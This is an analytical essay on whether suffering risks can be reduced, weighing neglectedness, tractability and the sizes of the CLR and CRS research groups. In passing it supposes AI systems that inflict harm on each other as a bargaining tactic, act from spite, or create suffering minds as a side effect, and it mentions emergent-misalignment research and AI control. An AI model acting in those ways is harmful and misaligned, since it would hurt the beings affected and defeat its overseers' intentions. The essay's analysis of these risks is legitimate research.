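# Can suffering risks be reduced? The arguments and the evidence

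## What are suffering risks, and what would make reducing them tractable?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind a far future in which our descendants or artificial intelligences might settle other planets and run enormous numbers of computer-based minds, some of which might be able to suffer. Nothing on that scale has ever happened. These writers often cite factory farming as a precedent, although hardly anyone involved in it wanted the animals to suffer. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and were killing about 70 billion a year by 2020.

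The concept of s-risks grew out of work on existential risk. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objected that this definition lumps extinction together with futures full of suffering, although many value systems would not rank extinction as the worst outcome. S-risks and existential risks overlap only partly. In the article's example, an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones is an s-risk but hardly an existential risk, since only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy.

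How much weight to give that one in ten billion is a moral question. Many people who work on s-risks hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that prioritize reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, over other goals. Other views lead to similar conclusions. One is that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral, which DiGiovanni counts among the positions that recommend preventing lives dominated by suffering when considering the long term.

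Two research groups focus on s-risks. One of them, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), formerly the Foundational Research Institute, published much of the early writing on the subject. According to its *Research* page, CLR now aims to reduce the risk of the worst outcomes that could follow when people build and use advanced AI.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) holds that people who want to help others as effectively as possible should consider making s-risks a top priority. Besides AI, it is also interested in moral circle expansion (extending moral concern to more kinds of beings) and in reducing political polarisation.

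### How the definition changed

The early definition of suffering risks comes from *S-risks*, a talk Max Daniel (2017) gave to a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. It set an absolute threshold, an amount of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Lukas Gloor and his colleagues at CLR later replaced this with a relative threshold, under which the suffering has to be significant compared with the suffering one should expect the future to contain.

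Gloor has given two reasons for the change. First, under the old wording a risk could qualify even if it made up too little of expected future suffering to be a plausible priority for anyone, including people who put suffering first, and this made s-risks in general look unimportant. Second, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants occasionally have headaches might well contain more suffering than the whole history of Earth, and calling that future an s-risk sounded like a demand to prevent it. Nobody at CLR had meant this, but over the years readers kept telling them that it was off-putting.

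Suppose all suffering on Earth so far amounts to 1 unit, and the future contains 10,000 units in expectation. An event that would cause 100 units easily passes the old test but fails the new one, because it accounts for at most 1% of the expected total. An event with a 10% chance of causing 50,000 units passes both, because it accounts for 5,000 units in expectation, half the total.

Under the new definition, any s-risk is already a large part of expected suffering. Anyone who puts suffering first and cares about the long-term future should therefore treat s-risks as a top priority, provided that somebody can reduce them. Most of the argument now depends on that condition. CLR's article builds a little tractability into the definition by counting only "action-relevant" suffering in the comparison, since suffering that nobody can influence might dwarf everything else. But this only limits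 the total against which an s-risk is measured, and it leaves open whether anyone can reduce a particular s-risk.

### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted s-risks by how the suffering comes about, and DiGiovanni uses the same classes.

In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of something an agent does for other reasons. A civilisation that needs vast amounts of computation might use digital minds that suffer as they work, much as slaveholders caused suffering mostly in pursuit of profit.

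In an agential s-risk, an intelligent being causes suffering on purpose. DiGiovanni's clearest example is a sadistic ruler who acquires advanced technology and power that nobody can take away.

Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. For example, many other planets may have animals that suffer from predation and disease, as animals on Earth do, with no one there to help them.

DiGiovanni's category of agential s-risks covers more than malice. It also includes cases where two AI systems with different goals fail to compromise and one inflicts harm as a tactic, although neither values suffering for its own sake. Daniel thought evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of what people should worry about. His examples of accidental s-risks were a first generation of artificial minds that suffer but cannot communicate in written language, and an AI system that runs simulations containing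 sentient beings because it needs the results.

The classes matter for tractability because they call for different measures. If engineers can easily build digital workers that do the work without suffering, DiGiovanni reasons, the problem is unlikely to arise by default. Otherwise, someone has to care enough to pay the extra cost. Reducing the risk from a sadistic ruler depends instead on influencing who gets power. Only a civilisation that can travel to other planets could relieve suffering there, but it could also cause suffering on a far larger scale than before. Baumann's typology also includes unknown s-risks, for which nobody can design a specific remedy.

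### The argument that Daniel rejected

Daniel argued against going straight from the size of these outcomes to a plan of action. He rejected the argument that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, that s-risks are the worst risks, and that the best thing to do is therefore to prevent s-risks. He added that he was not accusing anyone of having argued this way.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the claim that s-risks are the worst risks is true more or less by definition. Daniel classified risks by scope (how many individuals the outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Daniel argued that chickens in battery cages have lives so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence, and an s-risk combines roughly that severity with a far larger scope.

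The opening premise is the problem, because an outcome's position on the grid doesn't show how probable it is, whether anyone can prevent it, or how many people are already trying. If s-risks had a probability of zero, or if no effort could reduce them, working on them would make no sense, however terrible they might be. Daniel did allow that someone might give special priority to averting the very worst outcomes as a matter of values. He doubted that values alone were enough for the argument to work, and he seems right, since ranking outcomes doesn't give us a way to prevent them.

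Daniel then offered what he called initial thoughts on the missing criteria. On probability, he argued that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction through AI, because they require only technologies that people who worry about AI already take seriously. The two most important are superintelligent AI and artificial sentience, the capacity of a machine to have experiences. He also denied that this was a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that a bad enough hell is worth avoiding however improbable it is.

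He claimed less about tractability. He said reducing s-risks was "at least minimally tractable", because some existing work in AI safety and AI policy already does it, and because broader measures such as stronger international cooperation might make destructive conflict less likely. He gave the toy example of a superintelligent AI that by default shuts down after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, but it would end any suffering that would otherwise last longer. The example shows that a measure can reduce s-risks while leaving extinction risk about the same, but it isn't evidence that anyone could build the mechanism.

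Daniel also asked whether a cause this strange could attract money and support. He pointed out that people had ridiculed worries about superintelligent AI ten years earlier, but by 2017 Bill Gates was endorsing a book on the subject. That is decent evidence that odd causes can win backing, but they can do so even if nobody has found a way to reduce the risk.

DiGiovanni argues for reducing suffering risks in three steps. First, people should focus on the long-term future, both because most beings with moral standing will live then and because it is feasible to have a predictably good influence on them. Second, reducing intense suffering should be among the top priorities for that future. Third, the most effective way to do so, given tractability, is to steer away from the worst plausible outcomes. The first step assumes that people can predictably improve the long-term future, and the third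 assumes that effort goes furthest when spent on avoiding the worst outcomes. If either assumption is wrong, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the moral premise in the second step is true.

DiGiovanni names two properties an intervention must have for reducing s-risks to be feasible. It must prevent some precondition of s-risks that is contingent, meaning that near-term events decide whether it comes about, and the result must be persistent, meaning that it does not easily change back. Suppose that campaigners win a ban on some cruel use of digital minds. If every government would have passed the ban anyway, the campaign changed nothing. If the next government repeals it, the campaign achieved only a few years of protection, which is close to nothing on the timescale at issue.

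### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

To set the size of a problem against what effort can achieve, effective altruists commonly use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at a project that grew into the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form the following year. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people deciding what to work on, splits the good that an extra dollar does into three ratios:

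good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The ratios on the right-hand side are, from left to right, importance (which 80,000 Hours calls "scale"), tractability ("solvability") and neglectedness. The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

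80,000 Hours estimates the middle ratio by asking what share of the remaining problem would be solved if the direct effort on it doubled. It counts chances at their expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction. For s-risks, "solving 1%" is best read as cutting the expected suffering from them by 1%. The probability that Daniel found missing from the flawed argument then belongs under importance, since expected suffering is probability times severity.

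An example with invented numbers shows how the ratios interact. Problems A and B are equally important, but A is small and obscure, while B has a well-funded field.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 100 units | 100 units |
| Current spending per year | $5M | $200M |
| Share solved by a doubling | 1% | 5% |
| Good done by a doubling | 1 unit | 5 units |
| Good done by an extra $1M | 0.2 units | 0.025 units |

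The last row uses a linear approximation. Doubling the effort on A costs $5M and yields 1 unit, so $1M yields 0.2 units. Doubling the effort on B costs $200M and yields 5 units, so $1M yields 0.025 units. An extra $1M therefore yields eight times as much in A, even though B is five times more tractable. The approximation is a little crude for A, where $1M is a fifth of the whole budget. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, in which case $1M yields about 0.26 units in A and 0.036 in B, still roughly seven times as much in A.

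A's eightfold lead over B is small by 80,000 Hours' standards. The organisation scores problems on a logarithmic scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, so A leads by about 1.8 points, and it treats any gap of 3 points or fewer as more of a close call. The lead also depends on the estimate that doubling effort would solve 1% of A, which is hard to verify. If the true figure is below 0.125%, A falls behind B. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, and the scores usually come from judgement calls where progress needs new techniques. It is hard to see how anyone could tell 1% from 0.125% in a field that has never observed a success.

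Tractability can also be negative. If doubling the effort made A 1% worse, the extra $1M would do 0.2 units of harm. Neglectedness multiplies harm just as it multiplies good, so a badly spent dollar does more damage in a tiny field than in a crowded one. The standard scoring table has no row for negative tractability. Its lowest entry is 0.01% of the problem solved, and its scores are logarithmic, so they can't be extended to negative numbers. Negative tractability is a real possibility for s-risks, where people often cannot tell whether an action helps or harms on balance. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering, extinction and other disasters in relation to one another partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

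### Neglectedness and marginal returns

The main objection to the framework is that neglectedness is only one of several things that determine what an extra dollar achieves. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours version, argues that the middle terms add no information because they cancel, so one might as well multiply and divide by any other quantity. The ratios also fail for a problem nobody works on, because any first step is an infinite percentage increase in resources.

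Tractability can be defined more directly as the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves. Neglectedness is then one of several influences on tractability rather than a separate factor in the formula. Other influences include the strength of political opposition, other people's incentives to solve the problem, and the amount of coordination a solution requires. An extra dollar may therefore achieve more in a crowded field where governments are willing to act than in a neglected one where every step meets resistance.

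The case for giving neglectedness special weight rests on diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves worse ones for those who come later. 80,000 Hours argues that this is the usual pattern. *Against neglectedness* replies that this is an empirical claim that should be checked in each field, and gives reasons why it may be wrong. Larger organisations can take on risky projects that small ones cannot. People are often not rational enough to pick the best opportunities first. Work on some problems, such as developing a vaccine, produces almost no benefit until it is complete, so early work is worth no more than late work.

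The defence of the framework is practical. Estimating directly what an extra dollar achieves would be better, but 80,000 Hours regards such estimates as extremely hard to make for original research, or in any field with no known interventions. Reducing s-risks fits that description well. A rough look at how big a problem is and how many people work on it at least gives a place to start. People therefore apply the framework to s-risks in just the circumstances where they know least about tractability.

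80,000 Hours cautions that neglect is a promising sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as not valuing what is at stake. CLR's article gives reasons of that sort for the neglect of s-risks: people avoid thinking about horrors, they lean towards optimism, and many have never heard of the scenarios. It then infers that several easy gains should still be available. That inference isn't safe, because the difficulty of reducing s-risks would explain the neglect equally well. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, a huge problem whose causes only a tiny number of institutes study, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to solve.

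A field with few researchers may also have easy gains that nobody can recognise yet. *Against neglectedness* points out that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone knows which opportunities are good, and that returns may rise during this work. Much s-risk research appears to be at this stage. DiGiovanni describes a large part of it as a search for interventions that would still help if the current understanding of s-risks turned out to be wrong.

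## How neglected is the work?

In the 80,000 Hours problem profile *'S-risks'*, Benjamin Hilton (2022) estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working on s-risks. 80,000 Hours still gave that figure in October 2025, for people working "explicitly" on reducing s-risks. It presents the number as a belief and describes no method, so the figure is an informed guess. That it stayed the same for three years is little evidence about whether the field grew.

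Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) gives a more detailed estimate of about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. The top of that range is five times the bottom. We should treat the s-risk figure with at least as much caution, because it covers a smaller and less well-known field.

### People who name s-risks as their goal

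Staff numbers give a rough check on how neglected the work is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists nine staff, four research affiliates and eight summer research fellows for 2026. The Center for Reducing Suffering is smaller. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asked individual donors, its only source of money, for $200,000 to support the equivalent of three full-time people in 2026. It said $100,000 would let it keep its key staff.

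If CRS met its target, the two groups together have about 12 full-time staff, or 16 people with the affiliates, and 24 during the summer. The total would reach 50 only if independent researchers and people at other organisations outnumbered all of these. "Fewer than 50" is therefore plausible, and the true number could be well below that.

CLR's finances are easier to trace because it files accounts with the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The income and spending figures below come from the Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. The employee numbers come from Open Charities' *Center on Long-Term Risk*, which republishes data from the register.

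| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £3.38m | £3.04m | £2.31m |
| Spending | £1.72m | £2.01m | £2.36m |
| Employees | 15 | 13 | 17 |

CLR has grown a great deal since volunteers started it in 2013. According to its *Transparency* page, it spent $28,422 in 2014. But its income fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024 while its spending rose by more than a third, so in 2024 it spent slightly more than it took in. It still ended the year with net assets of £2.64 million, a little more than a year's spending.

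CLR's executive director then stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left in August, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Departures in 2024 and 2025 also forced CLR to cut back its community building. It asked donors for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget and keep 12 months of reserves, and hoped to hire one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. CLR updated its *Transparency* page in October 2026 but listed no budget for that year, so the staff list is the best guide to its present size. The list has nine staff, compared with 17 employees in 2024. That looks like a steep fall, but the two figures may count part-timers and people who left during the year differently.

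S-risk work looks considerably more neglected when measured by money than by number of people. At the exchange rate CRS uses, CLR's 2024 spending comes to about $3.1 million, and adding CRS's target brings the total to $3.3 million. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people and $1 billion a year go to AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to act as intended, and limiting the damage if they don't). On these figures, alignment and control is about 20 times larger than s-risk work by number of people and 300 times larger by money. The true ratio for money is probably lower, because the $1 billion is a deliberately high, order-of-magnitude estimate and the $3.3 million leaves out anyone outside CLR and CRS.

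### People whose work bears on s-risks

Many people may reduce s-risks while working towards other goals. 80,000 Hours gives the example of cooperative AI, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems' interactions with one another and with people, even when each system seems safe by itself. Research on digital minds addresses whether artificial workers would suffer. Moral advocacy affects whether people would care about that suffering, and political stability affects what kind of ruler gets advanced technology.

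80,000 Hours thinks only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, and only a handful on how to treat digital minds. Its estimate of 1,000 people for alignment and control draws on a 2025 tally of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time researchers. There seem to be no comparable counts for cooperative AI, moral advocacy or political stability, but adding alignment and control alone raises the total from under 50 to about 1,000.

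The groups overlap, so adding up their sizes could count some people twice. CLR's empirical researchers study misalignment in language models, so a tally of alignment researchers could easily include them. CLR's former fellows are even harder to classify. Its team page names 57 summer fellows from 2020 to 2025, three of whom are now staff and two affiliates. *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser* (2023) mentions others who went on to organisations such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities. Some of them may still choose projects with s-risks in mind, and a count by employer would miss them.

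Neighbouring groups can also be large by the standards of this field. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), which is more than CLR and CRS together spend in a year. The money was for follow-on work on AI-enabled coups, new work on digital rights and space governance, and training more people in these areas. It is unclear how much of this should count as work to reduce s-risks, since coups and space governance matter for many other reasons.

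### Weighting people by how much their work helps

Counting everyone who does relevant work overstates the effort to reduce s-risks, because much of that work may do little about them. 80,000 Hours warns that only some work in related areas is likely to be among the best ways to reduce s-risks.

Pandemic preparedness shows how much a spending estimate can shrink when only relevant work is counted. 80,000 Hours reports that the world spent about $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024, but most of it would not help against a novel engineered pandemic. Some pays for vaccines against known diseases, and some for defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. The biosecurity expert Greg Lewis weighted the spending by relevance and arrived at $1–10 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, probably less than $100 million goes to the measures that seem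 most effective in the worst cases, which is less than a thousandth of the $130 billion.

The same exercise for s-risks would need numbers that nobody has. All the numbers in the illustration below are invented except the 1,000, which matches 80,000 Hours' figure. A weight of 1 means a person reduces s-risks as much as the average person who works on them explicitly.

| Group | People | Low weight | High weight | Weighted people |
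|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit s-risk work | 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Cooperative AI and digital minds | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 to 50 |
| Alignment and control | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 100 |
| Moral advocacy | 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 5 to 50 |
| Political stability | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Total | 106,140 | | | 65 to 1,240 |

The explicit count is 40 people, the broad count is over 100,000, and the weighted count is between 65 and 1,240. Most of that range comes from political stability, the group with the loosest connection to s-risks, because it has 100,000 people and a weight of just 1% adds 1,000 to the count. Weights can also be negative. DiGiovanni thinks it unlikely that alignment work is robustly positive for reducing s-risks. A weight of −0.05 for alignment work would subtract 50 from the weighted count and reduce the low total to 15, fewer than the 40 people who work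 on s-risks explicitly.

These differences affect the neglectedness term of the three-factor formula. One extra worker adds 2.5% to a pool of 40 but 0.08% to a pool of 1,240. That 31-fold difference equals about three points on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, enough to decide many comparisons between problems.

Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to estimate tractability for the same pool of people. Suppose that doubling the pool of 1,240 would cut the expected suffering from s-risks by 10%. On a linear approximation, one more worker cuts it by about 0.008%. Dividing the 10% by 40 gives 0.25%, which is 31 times too high, because the 10% cut would take 1,240 more workers, not 40. A writer can easily make this mistake by citing "fewer than 50" to show that s-risks are neglected, then pointing to AI safety and international cooperation to show that they are tractable, without noticing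 that the pool has changed.

### Work that other people do anyway

DiGiovanni raises the same difficulty as an objection to the case from neglect. The most effective ways of reducing s-risks may also be effective ways of pursuing other goals. If so, people with those goals will take them up, and the problem is less neglected in practice than it appears. His example is political polarisation. Reducing it arguably reduces s-risks, but many people already work on it because they want governments to function better.

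DiGiovanni argues that people with other goals are unlikely to take some of the opportunities to reduce s-risks. He says that work on conflict between powerful AI systems gets little attention compared with efforts to advance AI, and even with alignment. He adds that a problem deserves priority only if it is difficult or obscure enough that others might fail to solve it without help from people trying to prevent s-risks.

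It makes more sense to ask how neglected a particular piece of work is than how neglected s-risks are as a whole. Someone who works on polarisation because of s-risks joins many people already working on it, and it doesn't matter that few of them share that motive. But for a question that only people worried about s-risks would think to ask, the relevant pool might be five researchers. A head count for the whole field can't show how neglected either task is, whichever measure it uses.

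A neglected topic may also stop being neglected soon after someone makes progress on it. CLR collaborated on the first paper about emergent misalignment, in which language models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour become malicious more generally. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed it up. CLR also helped develop a remedy that Anthropic was working on at the same time, so at least part of the benefit would probably have arrived without CLR.

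### What neglect proves

When work really is neglected, DiGiovanni infers only that other people are less likely to have already taken the best opportunities. This is compatible with the rival inference that people stay away because little can be done. Simple probabilities show when each inference should outweigh the other.

Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being tractable (all the numbers here are invented). If it is tractable, there is a 60% chance that people neglect it, and if it is intractable, a 90% chance. Learning that people neglect it then lowers the probability that it is tractable from 50% to 40%, so neglect is some evidence of intractability. Now suppose that an extra worker on a tractable problem achieves 10 units of good if the problem is neglected and 1 unit if it is crowded, and achieves nothing on an intractable problem. The expected good from an extra worker is 4 units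 on a neglected problem. On a crowded problem, which has an 80% chance of being tractable, it is only 0.8 units. The extra worker is therefore expected to do five times as much good on the neglected problem, even though it is half as likely to be tractable.

The result reverses if people would rarely ignore a tractable problem. If the chance that they would ignore one is 5% instead of 60%, a neglected problem has only about a 5% chance of being tractable and offers about 0.5 units, compared with 0.9 for a crowded one. The case for untaken opportunities therefore holds only if people would quite often ignore s-risks even when they could do something about them, and if returns fall steeply as a field fills up.

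General experience gives the rival inference some support. 80,000 Hours observes that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be somewhat less solvable, though it still believes some problems are far more pressing than others.

Farm animal welfare is the best precedent for a neglected problem on which cheap progress was possible. According to 80,000 Hours, philanthropists give about $400 million a year to ending factory farming, roughly 0.03% of total philanthropic funding in the United States. Yet one campaign for cage-free eggs, which cost about $85 million over ten years, persuaded hundreds of companies to change suppliers and has kept around a billion hens out of cages.

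However, campaigners in that field could compare results to see where to put their money. Advocates had also tried to persuade individuals to stop eating meat, but the number of vegetarians and vegans stayed basically flat for 20 years. Work on s-risks lacks that kind of feedback, so even if equally good opportunities exist, people may have trouble telling them apart from the failures.

### Why people might stay away

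S-risk work could be neglected for several reasons other than intractability. One possible reason is that suffering-focused ethics is a minority view, so most people who care about the long-term future would rather prevent extinction. This is plausible, but it is in tension with another argument for s-risk work. DiGiovanni argues that the cause is robust under moral uncertainty because most moral views hold that severe suffering should be prevented. The wider that agreement, the less of the neglect a shortage of sympathetic people can explain. Both claims can be true only if most people agree that s-risks are bad but give something else higher priority.

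Suffering risks may also be neglected because they seem strange, as AI safety once was. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015. Many more people now work on AI safety, but 80,000 Hours says it is much harder to know whether one is making progress on AI risk than on global health or factory farming.

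Distress probably deters some people too, since the work involves thinking at length about torture and helplessness. But it can't be the whole explanation, because animal advocates face distressing material every day and their field attracts far more money than work on s-risks does. The comparison is imperfect, since animal advocates can see results, such as hens freed from cages, and this may make grim work easier to bear.

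People may also have looked at the problem and ranked it lower for other reasons. 80,000 Hours says it focuses on extinction partly because it guesses that futures worse than extinction are much less likely, which is a judgement about importance. It also says it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities to work on s-risks than on its top priorities. This is closer to the rival inference, although a small field that few people have explored would have few known opportunities in any case.

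The low head count may also partly reflect a shortage of positions, since two small organisations can train only so many newcomers. CLR received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship but kept the group to four so that it could mentor them well. At least some people who want to do this work therefore can't get in.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful people to ask why so few work on s-risks are those who hold suffering-focused views, know the arguments about s-risks and can bear to work on them, but work on something else, such as farm animals. Moral disagreement, the strangeness of the topic and distress can't explain their choice. If most of them said they couldn't find a job in the field, its small size would be little evidence about tractability. But if most had looked for something useful to do about s-risks and found nothing, that would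 considerably strengthen the case that the field is small because there is little people can usefully do.

CLR's former fellows come close to being such a sample. They knew the subject well enough to win a place and spent a summer on it, and 52 of the 57 from 2020 to 2025 are now neither staff nor affiliates. That number alone is weak evidence, since CLR could never have hired them all. Their reasons for leaving would be more informative, especially if those who declined an offer answered separately. Some would be wrong about what can be done, but they would be judging the work from experience.

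Talk of superintelligence and digital minds has become much less strange since 2022, which offers another way to test whether strangeness is the main reason so few people work explicitly on s-risks. If it is, their number should rise over the next few years, provided there is money to pay them. If cooperative AI and digital minds attract many new people but explicit s-risk work does not, strangeness is a poor explanation.

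The most direct test of whether useful work has been neglected is to see what additional researchers find. CLR has started drafting policies to propose to AI companies, meant to make advanced AI systems more likely to bargain in ways that avoid catastrophic conflict. If companies readily adopt cheap measures that nobody had proposed to them before, then others had left opportunities untaken, though showing that the measures reduce s-risks would take further evidence. If several more researchers spend years on the problem and produce nothing that a company or government could act on, others probably stayed away for good reason.

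## Is it easier to prevent the worst outcomes than to secure a good future?

Those who think suffering risks can be reduced argue that avoiding a terrible future is easier than bringing about a very good one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 article, Althaus and Gloor compare creating vast happiness without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye in the space of all possible outcomes. They say that avoiding whole classes of bad outcomes "could arguably be easier".

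In further support of this, DiGiovanni argues that preventing s-risks from AI may take only part of the control over AI that a good future would require, and that a few extreme outcomes may account for much of the suffering we should expect. If the second claim is true, preventing those outcomes would do a lot of good, but that doesn't show that anyone can prevent them. In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Baumann also argues for making s-risks a top priority, and he focuses on those he considers realistic and avoidable.

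### Many conditions or few

DiGiovanni suggests that a massive increase in suffering may be easier to prevent than a truly utopian future is to secure, because the utopia requires many desirable conditions at once, while the increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition. Suppose a good future needs ten independent things to go right, and each has a 90% chance (the numbers in this and every later example are invented). The chance that all ten go right is only 35%, and making one of them certain raises it to 39%. Now suppose a terrible future needs a sadistic ruler, technology that can cause suffering on a vast scale, and nobody able to remove the ruler. Eliminating any one of these conditions would prevent that future.

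The argument that prevention is easier works for a single terrible future, but there are probably many kinds. CLR's case that s-risks are likely enough to matter depends on there being many. If an AI lacked compassion, a single plan that served its goals and involved vast suffering could be enough to cause one. So the chance that at least one happens may be fairly high, even if each scenario is improbable.

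Suppose there are twenty independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one s-risk is 18%, and completely closing one route lowers it only to 17%. Avoiding all of them requires twenty things to go right, and utopia was supposed to be hard for the same reason, that many things must all go right. With more routes, s-risks become more likely and closing any one route removes a smaller share of the risk.

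The asymmetry still holds if many routes share a cause. If one measure closed ten of the twenty routes, the chance would fall to just under 10%. DiGiovanni's argument assumes that a fairly small set of factors, over which people alive now have some influence, accounts for large fractions of expected suffering. Without such factors, the problem would resemble mental illness. If most mental illnesses have no single root cause, someone who wants to improve mental health may have to choose among separate treatments for many conditions.

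CLR also suggests that more arrangements of matter would contain strong suffering than would contain something people value highly. That would make good futures harder to achieve, but it would also mean there are more bad outcomes to avoid. Gloor has since guessed that near-perfect futures on a cosmic scale are rare, as are futures with vast suffering and hardly any happiness. If he is right, most futures avoid the very worst outcomes by default.

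But when an outcome is already likely, effort can't make it much more likely. If there is already a 99% chance of avoiding an s-risk, preventing it entirely adds only one percentage point, compared with the four points gained above by securing one condition of a good future. Whether that one point is worth more depends on how bad the s-risk would be.

### Partial control over AI

Many researchers regard AI alignment as a hard technical problem. DiGiovanni explains that even if failure is not very likely by default, getting its probability close to zero is very difficult and may require, for example, very advanced methods for interpreting large neural networks. Reducing s-risks from AI, by contrast, may only require roughly steering what AI systems prefer and how they make decisions. Gloor infers that even someone who expects alignment to fail can do useful work by influencing which kind of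 misaligned AI results.

Some harmful traits, such as spite, look narrow enough to target directly. Training might favour AI systems that want to harm others, either unconditionally or in retaliation, and systems trained on human data might imitate human vengefulness. Keeping spite out of an AI seems easier than giving it a correct idea of a good future, because engineers wouldn't have to settle what people ultimately value.

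Removing spite does much less to reduce incidental s-risks, where suffering is a side effect. CLR argues that an AI whose goals include no explicit concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its objectives. To prevent that, engineers would have to make the AI care about suffering or keep it from gaining enough power to act. Making it care requires that it recognise suffering in unfamiliar minds and weigh it properly, which is a large part of the alignment problem. Limiting its power is what people working on AI control already attempt. Partial control is therefore most promising for deliberate harm, including harm that AI systems inflict on each other as a tactic, and least promising for suffering that arises as a side effect, which worried Daniel most.

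Reducing some s-risks may not require control over AI. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing malevolent people from causing them may be easier than finding predictable ways to influence AI, because AI behaviour might be much harder to model than human behaviour. Unlike superintelligent machines, cruel rulers have existed, so there is at least some historical evidence about them.

### If a safeguard is easy, others may install it

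The easier a safeguard is, the more likely somebody else will install it. The argument from partial control therefore conflicts with DiGiovanni's own condition that a problem be hard or obscure enough for others to leave unsolved. Suppose safeguard A would cut expected suffering by 20%, but AI companies have a 95% chance of adopting it without help from people worried about s-risks. Working on A then cuts expected suffering by only 1%. Safeguard B would cut it by 5% and has only a 40% chance of being adopted anyway, so working on B cuts expected suffering by 3%. If both take the same effort, it is better to work on B.

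Baumann (2020) argues in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* that if future actors will work on preventing s-risks, the problem is less neglected than it looks today. He distinguishes outcomes that are bad for everyone from outcomes that only a minority who care strongly about animals or artificial minds would consider bad. Self-interest gives people a reason to prevent only the first kind.

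A destructive war between AI systems is largely the kind of outcome that is bad for everyone, including the systems themselves, so each would have an incentive to avoid it. DiGiovanni replies that people have the same incentive and still fight wars, and that the well-studied causes of conflict between rational humans would apply to rational AIs too. The incentive might therefore not be enough to prevent war. The mistreatment of digital workers is a clearer case of a problem that others might neglect, since those who profit from the work would have no selfish reason to stop. Outside effort is then more likely to matter, but it would also meet more resistance, so the problem doesn't look easy to solve.

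### How concentrated is expected suffering?

Baumann adapts a model of Gloor's in which the future contains either no severe suffering, roughly as much as today, or an astronomical amount. Those who focus on worst cases hold that preventing the astronomical outcome matters most, because it would add so much more suffering than eliminating today's would remove that the difference outweighs its lower probability.

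Suppose the future has a 90% chance of containing 1 unit of suffering, a 9% chance of containing 10 units, and a 1% chance of containing 1,000 units. Expected suffering is then 0.9 + 0.9 + 10 = 11.8 units, and the extreme future accounts for about 85% of it. Moving a tenth of the extreme future's probability to the mildest future would cut expected suffering by 0.001 × 999, or about 1 unit, which is slightly more than the 0.9 units cut by abolishing all suffering in the mildest future.

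The next table repeats the calculation with lower probabilities for the extreme future and raises the probability of the mildest future by the same amount. It includes the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here 0 would mean that every future contains equal suffering, and values near 1 mean that a tiny share of futures contains almost all of it.

| Probability of the extreme future | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
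|---|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering (units) | 11.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Share from the extreme future | 85% | 36% | 5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Saved by moving a tenth of its probability to the mildest future | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Saved by abolishing suffering in the mildest future | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

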